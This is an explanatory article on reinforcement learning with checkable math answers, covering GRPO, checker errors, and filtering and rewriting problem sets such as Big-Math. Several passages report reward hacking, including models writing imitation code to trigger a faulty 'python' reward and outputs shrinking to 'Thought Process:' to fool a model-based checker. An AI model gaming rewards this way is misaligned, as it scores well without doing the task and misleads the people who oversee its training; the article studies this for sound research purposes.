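# Rewriting Mathematics Problems So That Their Answers Can Be Checked Automatically

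## How checked answers train a model, and what they demand of a problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. In mathematics, the model works through a problem and ends with an answer, which a program compares with a stored one without anyone reading the solution. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those whose answers matched. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

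The method needs many problems with stored answers, but few people have written problems for it. Existing collections come from school exams, competitions and online forums, and contain many proofs, multiple-choice questions and exercises with several parts. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-MATH*, started with about 640,000 problems and kept a little over 200,000 as written after removing duplicates and unsuitable problems. Rewriting can make some of the unsuitable problems usable.

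### One round of training

In one problem from that collection, a shopper buys a 100-dollar coat at 20% off, takes another 5 dollars off with a coupon, and pays 8% sales tax on the rest. The stored answer, or reference answer, is 81.00. In training, the model receives the problem with an instruction to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can easily find. It then writes several complete solutions, which differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random.

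For each attempt, a program called the checker extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *rStar2-Agent* to train a Microsoft mathematics model. An attempt that leaves out the coupon and arrives at 86.40 gets a reward of 0, and so does an attempt that gets every step right but miscopies the total.

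A reward of 1 says little by itself, since on an easy problem almost every attempt earns it. The algorithm therefore judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the average reward of the group as its baseline, where an older standard algorithm needed a second trained network to estimate one. The resulting number is the attempt's advantage:

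A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the coat problem and two of them match. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each matching attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other counts give other values:

| Rewarded attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt |
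|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Advantages of greater magnitude have a stronger effect, but a cap keeps any single update small. Every piece of text in an attempt has the same advantage, so if a rewarded solution contains both a good step and a bad one, the update favors both.

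A rare success has a large effect on training, as the table shows, but a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed has none. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. (It scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, which leaves the advantages unchanged because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.) A problem is therefore useful only if the particular model being trained solves it sometimes but not always. Albalak and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, could solve almost none of the problems in two competition collections, and the ones it could not solve would have taught it nothing under this scheme.

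This training loop works even though it is crude. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. The reward depended on the final answer and a simple layout rule, not on the reasoning. Over the run, the accuracy of the experimental model R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a trained neural network to score the reasoning tasks because, in their experience, such scorers invite reward hacking at large scale, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

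### What a wrong verdict teaches

All of this assumes that the reward is right. A false negative is a correct attempt that receives no reward. A false positive is a rewarded attempt whose answer or reasoning is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that including the reasoning is a choice, because a designer who cares only about final answers would not count a right answer reached by bad steps as a false positive. For anyone who wants the model to learn to reason, such an attempt is more worrying than a rewarded wrong answer, because comparing final answers cannot detect the bad steps.

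If the checker wrongly rejects one of the two correct attempts in the earlier example of eight, the other's advantage rises to +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. The model learns to avoid a good solution, or at least to avoid writing its answer that way. If the checker rejects both, all eight advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

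In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often checkers reject correct answers. They collected 226,000 attempts at problems from Big-Math that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and had two language models judge them again. Both models called the answer correct in 38.5% of cases, and the researchers found one mistake when they checked 200 of those cases by hand. The checker's errors did the most harm early in training, when it marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems, although every attempt was actually wrong on only about 35%. On roughly one problem in seven, the model therefore found a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

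A false positive has the opposite effect. If the checker accepts one wrong attempt alongside the two correct ones, all three get +1.29, so the update reinforces them equally and makes the mistake more likely next time. Shang and colleagues saw a version of this in a model that writes and runs code while solving problems, where nothing in the reward discouraged code errors. Among attempts that ended in the right answer, the share of code calls containing errors fell at first, then levelled off at around 10% for one base model and 15% for another.

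If a checker's errors are random, they scale the learning signal by roughly J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that do not. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a standard set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J is about 0.90. A language model acting as checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J is about 0.50. On this account, both kinds of error only slow learning, as long as J stays above zero.

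Real checkers make systematic errors, and accepting wrong answers can then do more harm than rejecting correct ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately built faults into the checker. When it rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer close enough to the true one, almost every attempt was earning a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. The worst fault was a reward for any attempt containing the word "python". The models began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the perfect checker.

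These experiments used simple sums and small models, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. The asymmetry is still plausible, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers a rejection, while training pushes it to repeat whatever earns an undeserved reward. False negatives also do harm. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing them in the *TinyV* experiments raised the final average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

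### What a problem must look like

How often these errors occur depends partly on the problem. Albalak and colleagues require every problem in their collection to have a single correct answer that a program can reliably check. The answer must also have a closed form and must not be easy to guess.

A problem must have one correct answer. For example, one problem says that a book sells at a profit of 12%, and that the profit would have been 18% had it sold for 18 dollars more, and asks what the book cost. The extra 18 dollars are 6% of the cost, so the cost is 300 dollars, and no sensible reading gives another answer. Another problem from the same collection asks for the angles at which the parabola y = x² − x meets the x-axis. The curve crosses the axis with slopes −1 and 1, so the reference answer is 3π/4 and π/4, measured counterclockwise from the positive axis. A solver who takes "angle"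 to mean the acute angle between curve and axis gets π/4 at both points without making a mathematical mistake, but the checker will mark that answer wrong. Albalak and colleagues print this problem as a sample of their finished collection, which suggests that such cases are hard to catch.

A problem should not let the solver pick from a short list of possible answers, because guessing would succeed too often. "What is the smallest prime factor of 221?" has the answer 13, and a model that has not done the division is unlikely to guess it. "Is 221 a prime number?" tests much the same knowledge, but a coin toss gets it right half the time. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. With four options, eight blind guesses earn two rewards on average, and each lucky guess earns the same +1.73 as in the worked example. Problems that meet this requirement are usually called open-ended, which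 is a little misleading because each still has exactly one correct answer.

The problem must have a closed-form answer, meaning one number or one finite expression. For example, if real numbers x and y satisfy 4x² − 5xy + 4y² = 5 and s = x² + y², then 1/s_max + 1/s_min is 8/5, and a program can compare that value with a model's boxed answer. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" has no such answer. It has many correct proofs with few sentences in common, so matching attempts against a stored proof would reject nearly all the correct ones. Albalak and colleagues left proofs out because they saw no quick way to verify one written in ordinary language.

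These requirements are unrelated to whether a problem is good mathematics. The coat problem meets them and the proof about primes does not, even though the proof exercises far more reasoning.

### Why designers change the problem and not only the checker

Developers have put a lot of work into building checkers that produce fewer false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers and found that over 99% of the answers they accept are right, but that they miss about 14% of correct ones. Such rules can fail to equate 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran them through four common checker set-ups, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the two set-ups that rejected most, the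 main cause was whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Language models used as checkers are more flexible, and Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points of average accuracy by letting one review the rule-based checker's rejections, though training took about a quarter longer. But a model they trained specifically for checking scored better on a fixed test and then proved easier to fool during training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:", which its language-model checker accepted as correct.

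Stray periods are easier to handle than algebra. Shang and colleagues found that their rule-based checkers had trouble matching a product such as (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) with the same product written in a different order. A new rule could cover that case, but expressions can be equal in endlessly many ways, and each looser rule could let a wrong answer through. Shang and colleagues decided to train only on problems whose answers are integers. *DAPO* had already taken a similar approach, using a language model to change a question when its answer was not an integer so that the new answer would be one.

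Changing the problem also has a practical advantage, because it happens once, before training, when there is time to inspect the result. The checker runs on every attempt, more than five million times in the R1-Zero run, while the model keeps changing how it writes answers.

The checker still matters when answers are simple. One set-up Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected every integer below 10,000 that was off by one, but from 10,000 upward it accepted every one for which it returned a verdict. Rewriting can also introduce errors, because the rewriter is usually a language model too. If it changes the question and miscalculates the new answer, even a perfect checker will reject every correct attempt.

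## Sorting a raw collection: which problems to keep, rewrite or drop

Before rewriting anything, a developer has to sort the raw collection. The developer usually removes duplicates and test problems first, then finds a reference answer for each remaining problem, and then identifies its type. The developer can then decide whether to keep, rewrite or drop the problem.

Big-Math, which Albalak and colleagues released in February 2025, is a good example because they published counts for most steps. They began with 643,374 problems from school exams, competitions, a forum and a machine-written set of word problems, and finished with 251,122. Of those, 47,010 were rewritten from multiple-choice questions, and the other 204,112 keep close to their original wording.

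The first round of cleaning differed by source. For example, the researchers dropped 625 competition problems that contained drawing code because they assumed a model would need to see the picture. They also deleted stray text such as "proposed by" and "(1 point)". This round also removed near-copies and many problems without a usable answer, leaving 463,426 problems.

### Duplicates and test problems

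Training sets reuse many problems from one another. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million training problems to 20 original sources. Two sets with different names can therefore share many problems, and a model trained on both will see those problems too often.

Exact copies are easy to find. Albalak and colleagues removed 4,229 by comparing the problem texts, ignoring whitespace. To find reworded copies, they used a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, which can be used to score how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They tried cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.2 and chose 0.5, where a manual check found no duplicates left. At that cutoff, the filter matched 27,952 problems. It also catches versions of a problem with different numbers and sometimes groups problems that have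 little in common.

Problems from test sets must be dropped because a model that has trained on them can score well from memory. Albalak and colleagues looked for exact matches with 1,000 test problems from two benchmarks, but exact matching misses reworded copies. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared eight removal rules on 16 training sets, using pairs of training and test problems that two reviewers had labeled without seeing any rule's results. The relevant measures are precision, the share of flagged pairs that really overlap, and recall, the share of overlapping pairs that the rule flags.

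Xin reserved three training sets, including Big-Math, for the final comparison. On these, exact matching had perfect precision but a recall of only 7%. Flagging every pair with a similarity of at least 0.80 raised recall to 99%, but precision fell to 16%. A rule that had a language model judge many of the doubtful pairs reached 98% on both. (Recall here covers only pairs that one of the search methods had already turned up, so the true figures are probably lower.)

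A language model can still judge two problems to be the same when they are only related. For *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched for the five test problems most similar to each of their raw problems and asked a language model whether any was identical or a paraphrase. They report that their raw pool contained 90% of the problems in the 2024 AIME. But one of the matches they print pairs a question about the number of routes across a 20×20 grid with an AIME problem about paths across an 8×8 grid that turn exactly four times. The answers are 137,846,528,820 and 294, and the second problem needs a different argument. The 90% figure therefore probably includes AIME problems that are only related to problems in the pool, and the same judgments would have removed some usable training problems.

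Rewriting makes overlap with test questions harder to detect. Huang and colleagues found substantial overlap at similarities of around 80%, particularly where someone had converted a multiple-choice test question to another format, so the check is worth repeating after rewriting. Removing the overlaps does not seem to hurt training, since average scores on mathematics tests rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points in their four comparisons.

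### Finding the reference answer

Many sources have a written solution but no separate answer. Albalak and colleagues searched the solutions in their largest source for a boxed expression and dropped every problem whose solution did not contain exactly one. Otherwise, a program would have either no answer to compare or no way to identify the final one. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a further check for problems that already have a stored answer. A program extracts the answer from the solution again, and the problem stays only if the two agree.

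Forum discussions are messier. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract the final answer from forum threads. It found none for about 90,000 problems, so they used the most common answer among solutions that other models had written.

It helps to do this before sorting by type, because some type filters use the answer. Big-Math's true/false filter, for instance, searches the answer for the words "true" and "false".

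### Two filters for each type

Albalak and colleagues built two filters for each unwanted type, one of which looks for patterns in the text. For multiple choice, it searches for A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order, after deleting strings such as "ABCD" in "rectangle ABCD". For multi-part problems it looks for numbered parts, and for proofs it looks for "prove that" or "a proof". These patterns take little compute but match only exact wording, so the proof pattern misses a problem that starts with "Show that", or with "Prove" followed directly by an equation.

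The other filter is a prompt to a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt describes a type of problem, asks whether the given problem belongs to it, and for most types allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The longer prompts include examples of problems that belong to the type and problems that don't. The proof prompt, for instance, classifies "Does there always exist a sequence...?" as a proof question and "Find all n for which..." as an ordinary one.

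To improve these prompts, the researchers inspected 100 problems that the filter had flagged and 100 that it had passed in each round, then added difficult mistakes to the prompt as new examples. They stopped when recall was above 98% and precision above 90%, which took five to eight rounds for the multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no filters.

A problem counts as a match if either filter flags it:

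| Type | Text patterns | Language model | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 114,036 | 109,281 | 117,018 |
| Multi-part | unclear | unclear | 87,984 |
| Proof | 29,502 | 40,413 | 40,509 |
| Yes/no | 5,357 | 172 | 5,375 |
| True/false | 830 | 122 | 949 |

(For multi-part problems, the two separate totals that Albalak and colleagues print are too small to produce the combined one.)

Using both filters clearly helps with proofs, where the language model flagged 11,007 problems that the patterns missed. The two filters mostly agree on multiple choice, with 106,299 problems flagged by both. The yes/no figures are harder to believe, because the patterns found 4,615 such questions among the olympiad problems and the language model found none. Either the patterns are mostly right and the model's recall is far below 98%, or they are mostly wrong and the collection lost thousands of good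 problems. The filters also disagree on the machine-written word problems, where the patterns flagged 16,345 as multi-part and the model flagged only 2,298.

One problem can match several filters. For example, an exam question with two numbered parts and four options for each is both multiple choice and multi-part. Including the 27,952 reworded duplicates, the 279,787 matches come from only 233,907 problems.

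A problem can also match a filter and stay in the set. Of the 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 9,714 matched at least one filter, yet 9,257 are in the finished set, probably because most of these matches were duplicates, of which one copy stays. Subtracting the matches from the starting total therefore doesn't give the number of problems kept.

### What high recall costs

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 multiple-choice questions among many other problems. A cautious filter with 90% recall and 98% precision removes 90,000 of them, along with about 1,800 good problems. A strict filter with 98% recall and 90% precision removes 98,000, along with about 10,900 good problems. The strict filter therefore removes 8,000 more multiple-choice questions, but also about 9,000 more good problems.

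In general, the number of good problems lost is the number flagged times (1 − precision). Big-Math's real precision could be higher than the 90% minimum, but at exactly 90% the losses would be:

- 11,700 from the multiple-choice filter
- 8,800 from the multi-part filter
- 4,050 from the proof filter
- 540 from the yes/no filter
- 95 from the true/false filter

That makes about 25,000, or one for every eight problems that Big-Math kept in their original form. At that precision, 25,000 is an upper estimate, because another filter may correctly flag a problem that one filter flags wrongly.

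Strict filtering can still be worth the good problems it discards. With 200,000 problems left, losing one good problem matters little, whereas a model can be rewarded for a lucky guess each time it attempts a multiple-choice question that the filters missed. Albalak and colleagues made their filters strict on purpose. They suggest rechecking the problems on which the two filters disagree, which they think could recover thousands. For multiple choice, that would mean reviewing about 10,700 problems.

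A sample of 100 is also too small to confirm a recall of 98%. The multiple-choice filters left roughly 346,000 problems unflagged. Even if every flag was correct, 98% recall would mean that only about 2,400 of these, or 0.7 in every 100, were missed multiple-choice questions. Finding none in a sample of 100 unflagged problems makes it fairly certain only that the rate is below about 3%. At 3%, the filters would have missed about 10,400 questions and recall would be 92%. For yes/no questions, which are much rarer, such a sample gives almost no information about recall.

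### The decision for each type

Once the type is known, the main question is whether rewording a problem would leave it with exactly one answer that a program can check. For example, "What is the smallest prime factor of 221?" works just as well without its four options. But "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?" needs its options, and *Skywork* reports finding this question in its data without them.

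| Type of problem | Obstacle | Decision in Big-Math | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one closed-form answer | none | keep | |
| Multiple choice | guessing | rewrite without options, or drop if that fails | drop all |
| Yes/no, true/false | guessing | drop | ask for a value instead |
| Multi-part | several answers | drop | split, or keep one part |
| Proof | no short answer | drop | convert to a question with an answer |
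| Missing figure or linked page | not solvable as written | drop | restore the missing material |
| Chatty or untidy wording | unclear question | delete stray text | rewrite as a standard question |
| Long or wordy answer | checker errors | no separate rule | drop, or ask for a simpler quantity |
| Duplicate | repetition | keep one copy | |
| Test problem | inflated test scores | drop | |

A problem that matches several rows needs a remedy for each. For example, a two-part multiple-choice question still has two answers after its options are removed. This is one reason Albalak and colleagues ran their rewritten problems through all the filters again.

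### Other pipelines

Developers disagree most about proofs. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) and Moshkov and colleagues, both from the chip company NVIDIA, describe nearly the same procedure for forum problems. A language model checks whether each problem is valid and whether it is a proof, a multiple-choice question or a yes/no question. Both pipelines then drop the multiple-choice, yes/no and invalid problems. *Llama-Nemotron* also drops the proofs, while Moshkov and colleagues convert them into questions with an answer. Converted proofs make up almost half of their collection, OpenMathReasoning (260,000 of 540,000 problems).

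The decision also depends on the kind of training. Both NVIDIA teams used their problems to produce worked solutions for models to imitate. This method, supervised fine-tuning, does not need a checkable answer for every problem. In a fine-tuning experiment in *OpenThoughts* (2025), removing proof questions lowered the average score by 5.6 points, though the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. A developer can therefore leave proofs out of RLVR and still use them for fine-tuning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a separate set of 98,000 proof problems for fine-tuning, with examples of both writing proofs and checking them.

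Among the sets for reinforcement learning, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes some of the strictest rules. Its developers dropped all the unwanted types, along with problems that refer to figures, have long answers or are very short. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a less strict approach in which the researchers dropped proofs and multi-part problems but rewrote multiple-choice questions. Sorting by format cut their collection from 699,000 problems to 501,000. They then removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, along with some whose stored answer looked wrong, which left 38,000. In a pipeline like this, most of the problems removed are dropped because of their difficulty, not their type.

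He and colleagues worked in a different order, filtering by difficulty before rewriting. They had a language model, GPT-4o, rate every problem six times and kept only those with an average of at least 5 on a scale used for competition problems. They then had GPT-4o discard unsuitable types and rewrite chatty forum questions so that each asked for one specific answer. This order avoids rewriting easy problems, although the whole project still cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees. They admit that the finished set still contains some multiple-choice and true-or-false style questions.

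| Pipeline | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Multi-part | Proofs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albalak and colleagues | rewrite | drop | drop | drop | 643,374 → 251,122 |
| Moshkov and colleagues | drop | drop | no stated rule | convert | 580,000 → 540,000 |
| He and colleagues | some remain | some remain | no stated rule | drop if unsuitable | 2,869,000 → 95,000, plus 8,000 from another set |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | no stated rule | no stated rule | no stated rule | drop | about 105,000 before the difficulty filter |
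| *Magistral* | rewrite | no stated rule | drop | drop | 699,000 → 38,000 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | drop | drop true/false | drop | drop | about 49,000 at the end |

The sizes are not a ranking, since the pipelines began with different material and some also filtered by difficulty.

Newer recipes keep the same basic scheme. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes cutting about 20,000 competition problems and puzzles to 4,325, leaving out proofs, problems that need a diagram and problems whose answers have no stable format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes sorting questions more finely, into computation, proof, construction and existence. Construction questions are awkward for a checker because they can have many correct answers, and existence questions, such as "Does such a number exist?", are awkward because the answer is only yes or no.

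Even a careful sort by type leaves some unusable problems. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a language model to audit 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning, judging each four times and leaning toward removal. The audit rejected between 11% and 12%. Only 85 of these were proof-style questions, so the type filter had worked fairly well. Most of the rejected problems depended on a missing figure, were incomplete or ambiguous, or had a reference answer written in ordinary language.

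## Unclear, incomplete and multi-part problems

Even a problem of a suitable type may have no single answer that a checker could use. A well-posed problem contains everything the solver needs and has exactly one correct answer. Problems from exams and forums fall short of this in four main ways. Multi-part problems need separate treatment.

### Four defects

Some problems have lost information needed to solve them. For example, a problem may ask for the sum of a polygon's interior angles when only a missing figure showed the number of sides. A problem can also lose the definition of a symbol or the question itself. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes a set of problems from which either a necessary fact or the goal was deliberately removed.

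Other problems are ambiguous because they have two reasonable readings with different answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the example of computing the covariance of x = (1, 2, 3, 4) and y = (2, 3, 4, 5). The products of the deviations from the means add up to 5. Statisticians divide this sum by 4 if the data are a whole population and by 3 if the data are a sample, so the answer is either 5/4 or 5/3.

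A clear question can also have several correct answers. "Find a two-digit prime whose digits add up to 10" has the answers 19, 37 and 73, but the collection may store only one of them. Asking for the largest such prime would leave only one correct answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found many problems with more than one valid answer in DeepScaleR, a public training set. They started with model answers that an earlier team had labeled wrong, then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. In 9.0% of cases, the stored answer was not the only valid one. The share for the whole training set is probably lower, because this sample excludes every problem where the model's answer matched the stored one.

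The last defect is an unstated answer format. If a circular pond has a radius of 3 meters, its area is 9π square meters, but a solver may also write 28.27, or 28.26 if they take π as 3.14. One checker that Xin tested allows a difference of only one part in ten thousand, so it would not match either decimal to 9π. The coat problem from Big-Math avoids this by asking for the answer in dollars, rounded to two decimal places.

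Contradictory conditions cause similar trouble. If a problem describes a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, a length of 6 and a width of 5, the area is 24, 25 or 30, depending on which two numbers the solver uses. *FlowEdit* (2026) treats such problems as having several answers, one for each consistent set of conditions, whereas most earlier work treated them as unsolvable.

All these defects distort the reward. Suppose the stored covariance is 5/3, and three of eight attempts use the sample formula while the other five use the population formula. The three get an advantage of +1.29 and the five get −0.77, although all eight are correct. In the polygon problem, only attempts that guess the number of sides earn a reward, so the model learns to make up missing facts.

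### Testing whether a problem is well-posed

A program can find the most obvious gaps by searching the text for drawing code, image links, web addresses and phrases such as "as shown". *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) describes removing problems with links that the model cannot open. Albalak and colleagues also dropped every problem with a link, although they knew that some links only credit the source. Problems with drawing code may also be complete, since the code often contains the coordinates of the points and a model may be able to work out the figure from them. Text searches also miss missing figures that left no trace in the text.

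A language model can look for gaps that leave no such trace. One prompt in *HeaPA* (2026) asks whether a text contains a single, self-contained, well-posed problem with a numeric answer, and if so, what the answer is. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, break the judgment into smaller ones. A model first lists the problem's conditions and goals, then goes through five checks:

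1. The text is only a math problem, with no stray instruction such as "please rewrite" and no answer given away.
2. It has no language or typesetting errors that make it hard to read.
3. Each condition is possible on its own. A shape with a negative area fails here.
4. All the conditions can hold together. "x is even" and "x = 2k + 1 for some integer k" cannot.
5. The conditions are enough to work out everything the problem asks for. The polygon problem fails here.

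None of these five checks tests whether a problem can be read in more than one way. The covariance problem could pass all of them if the model assumes that the data are a sample, so ambiguity needs a separate check.

Shen and colleagues tested the procedure on 2,147 problems written by language models, of which experts had judged 848 to be flawed. They had selected for flawed problems, so this share does not indicate how common such problems are in ordinary collections. OpenAI's o4-mini classified 73.3% of the problems correctly when asked directly and 79.2% with the five checks. The fifth check, for completeness, was difficult, apparently because the model often saw gaps that were not there. Without it, o4-mini accepted about 89% of the sound problems instead of 86%, while the share of flawed problems among those it accepted rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

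Requiring two models to agree makes the test stricter. The pair that Shen and colleagues recommend accepted 11% of the flawed problems but only 63% of the sound ones. Suppose the same rates hold for a collection of 100,000 problems, 5,000 of them flawed. The pair would accept about 560 flawed problems and 59,600 sound ones, reducing the flawed share from 5% to 0.9%. But it would also discard about 35,400 sound problems, roughly eight for every flawed one it removed. A developer with plenty of problems might accept that loss, but it seems too large for rare olympiad problems.

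Models also disagree about what counts as a defect. *The Illusion of Robustness* gave three models the same prompt to flag ambiguous and underspecified questions. The share of questions flagged by at least one model was 42.1%, but the share flagged by all three was only 5.3%. Most of these questions required specialist knowledge, so the figures may not apply to school mathematics. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum because they worried that longer reasoning would lead the models to find problems everywhere.

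Experts can check a sample by hand. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students in mathematics rated research-level problems on notation, terminology, assumptions, clarity of the goal and references to missing text. Clarity of the goal received the worst ratings, though 92.8% of them were full marks.

### What two clusters of answers mean

A split in the model's own answers is another sign that a question may be unclear. If nine of 16 attempts at the covariance problem end in 5/3 and six in 5/4, the question is worth rechecking. But a common mistake can produce the same split even when a question has only one correct answer. Suppose a car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h because it spends more time at the lower speed, but a careless solver takes the midpoint and answers 50. Nine of 16 attempts might then end in 48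 and six in 50.

Two clusters can also contain the same answer in different forms. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) includes a problem on which four correct attempts gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5. A standard parser split a small base model's correct answers into separate groups on 123 of 500 problems, but on only 6 for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to merge equivalent answers before counting clusters, especially if the attempts come from a base model.

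The largest cluster of answers is not always correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The most common answer was correct 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. In about 9% of cases, then, the models found the correct answer but gave a wrong one more often. When the most common answer was wrong, the correct answer was missing from all 16 more than half the time, so two large clusters can both be wrong.

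Distinguishing ambiguity from error requires reading the solutions. For each cluster, a reviewer or another model can write down which interpretation of the question the solution uses, then check whether the wording allows that interpretation and whether the answer follows from it. Both covariance answers pass, but 50 km/h fails because average speed means total distance divided by total time.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) supports grouping the interpretations instead of the answers. Its examples include a question with few readings but many different answers, and questions whose different readings all led to the same answer. In mathematics, the "average" of 2, 4 and 6 is similarly 4 whether the solver takes the mean or the median, and this kind of ambiguity is harmless for RLVR.

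Answer clusters are still useful for deciding what to review first. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that ambiguous questions tend to produce more varied answers, and that their overall spread is a better predictor than the size of the largest cluster. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) flagged questions on which several models chose the same wrong option, or on which more models failed than their usual accuracy would predict, and reviewed each one by hand. Either pattern can result from a bad question, a wrong stored answer or a mistake the models share.

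When a question really is ambiguous, a rewriter can often tell from the stored answer which reading was intended. If that answer is 5/3, for example, the rewriter can change "covariance" to "sample covariance". This is risky when the stored answer is wrong. If the stored answer to the average-speed question were 50, the mean of the two speeds, a rewriter might change the question to ask for that mean, and the new problem would be well-posed but trivial.

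### How common these defects are, and what they do to training

One of the few counts for a public training set comes from the audit of OpenMathReasoning in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, which gave each rejected problem one main defect:

| Main defect | Problems | Share of all audited |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete problem or answer | 987 | 2.58% |
| Ambiguous problem | 433 | 1.13% |
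| Missing figure | 217 | 0.57% |

Together these make up 4.3%. The true share could be lower, because one rejection in four judgments was enough to remove a problem. If each judgment had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound problem, nearly 4% of sound problems would be removed. But the same model made all four judgments and may have missed the same defects each time, so the true share could also be higher. Collections not previously checked for validity probably contain more of these problems.

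There is less evidence on how such problems affect a model. Zhu and Kang replaced the answers to 10% of the problems in a mathematics set with wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.5%. They found no error rate low enough to be harmless. An ambiguous problem does similar damage when the stored answer matches the less common reading, but this experiment did not test ambiguity.

Their other experiment comes closer. In it, models turn ordinary questions into database queries, a task where ambiguous wording causes some of the errors in the training data. The researchers checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%) of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the originals. That is a large effect, but the share of faulty examples was also far higher than the audit found in OpenMathReasoning.

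Training on ill-posed problems might also make models less willing to admit that a question has no answer. Even training on ordinary problems may do this, though the results in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* are mixed. A 14-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on worked solutions, then trained with RLVR. When the prompt told the model to abstain if necessary, its abstention rate on questions that called for abstaining fell from 59.5% before training to 49.9% after. Without that instruction, the rate rose from 38.7% to 45.2%.

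Incomplete problems can be useful if their stored answer is that information is missing. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes a sentence containing a number from some of its training problems and makes "insufficient information" the expected response. Half of the training set consists of complete problems, because a model trained only on incomplete ones would learn to treat every problem as incomplete.

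### Turning several parts into one answer

Multi-part problems may be perfectly clear, but they have more than one answer. Consider this one:

The line y = 2x + k is tangent to the parabola y = x². (a) Find k. (b) Find the area of the triangle that the line forms with the two axes.

The line and the parabola meet where x² − 2x − k = 0. This equation has a single solution only if 4 + 4k = 0, so k = −1. The line y = 2x − 1 crosses the axes at (1/2, 0) and (0, −1), so the area is 1/4.

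The simplest option is to drop multi-part problems. Albalak and colleagues did so because they considered the scoring of partly correct answers an open research question, and *Magistral* gives the difficulty of checking as the reason. Multi-part problems are common in exams, though, so dropping them discards a lot of material.

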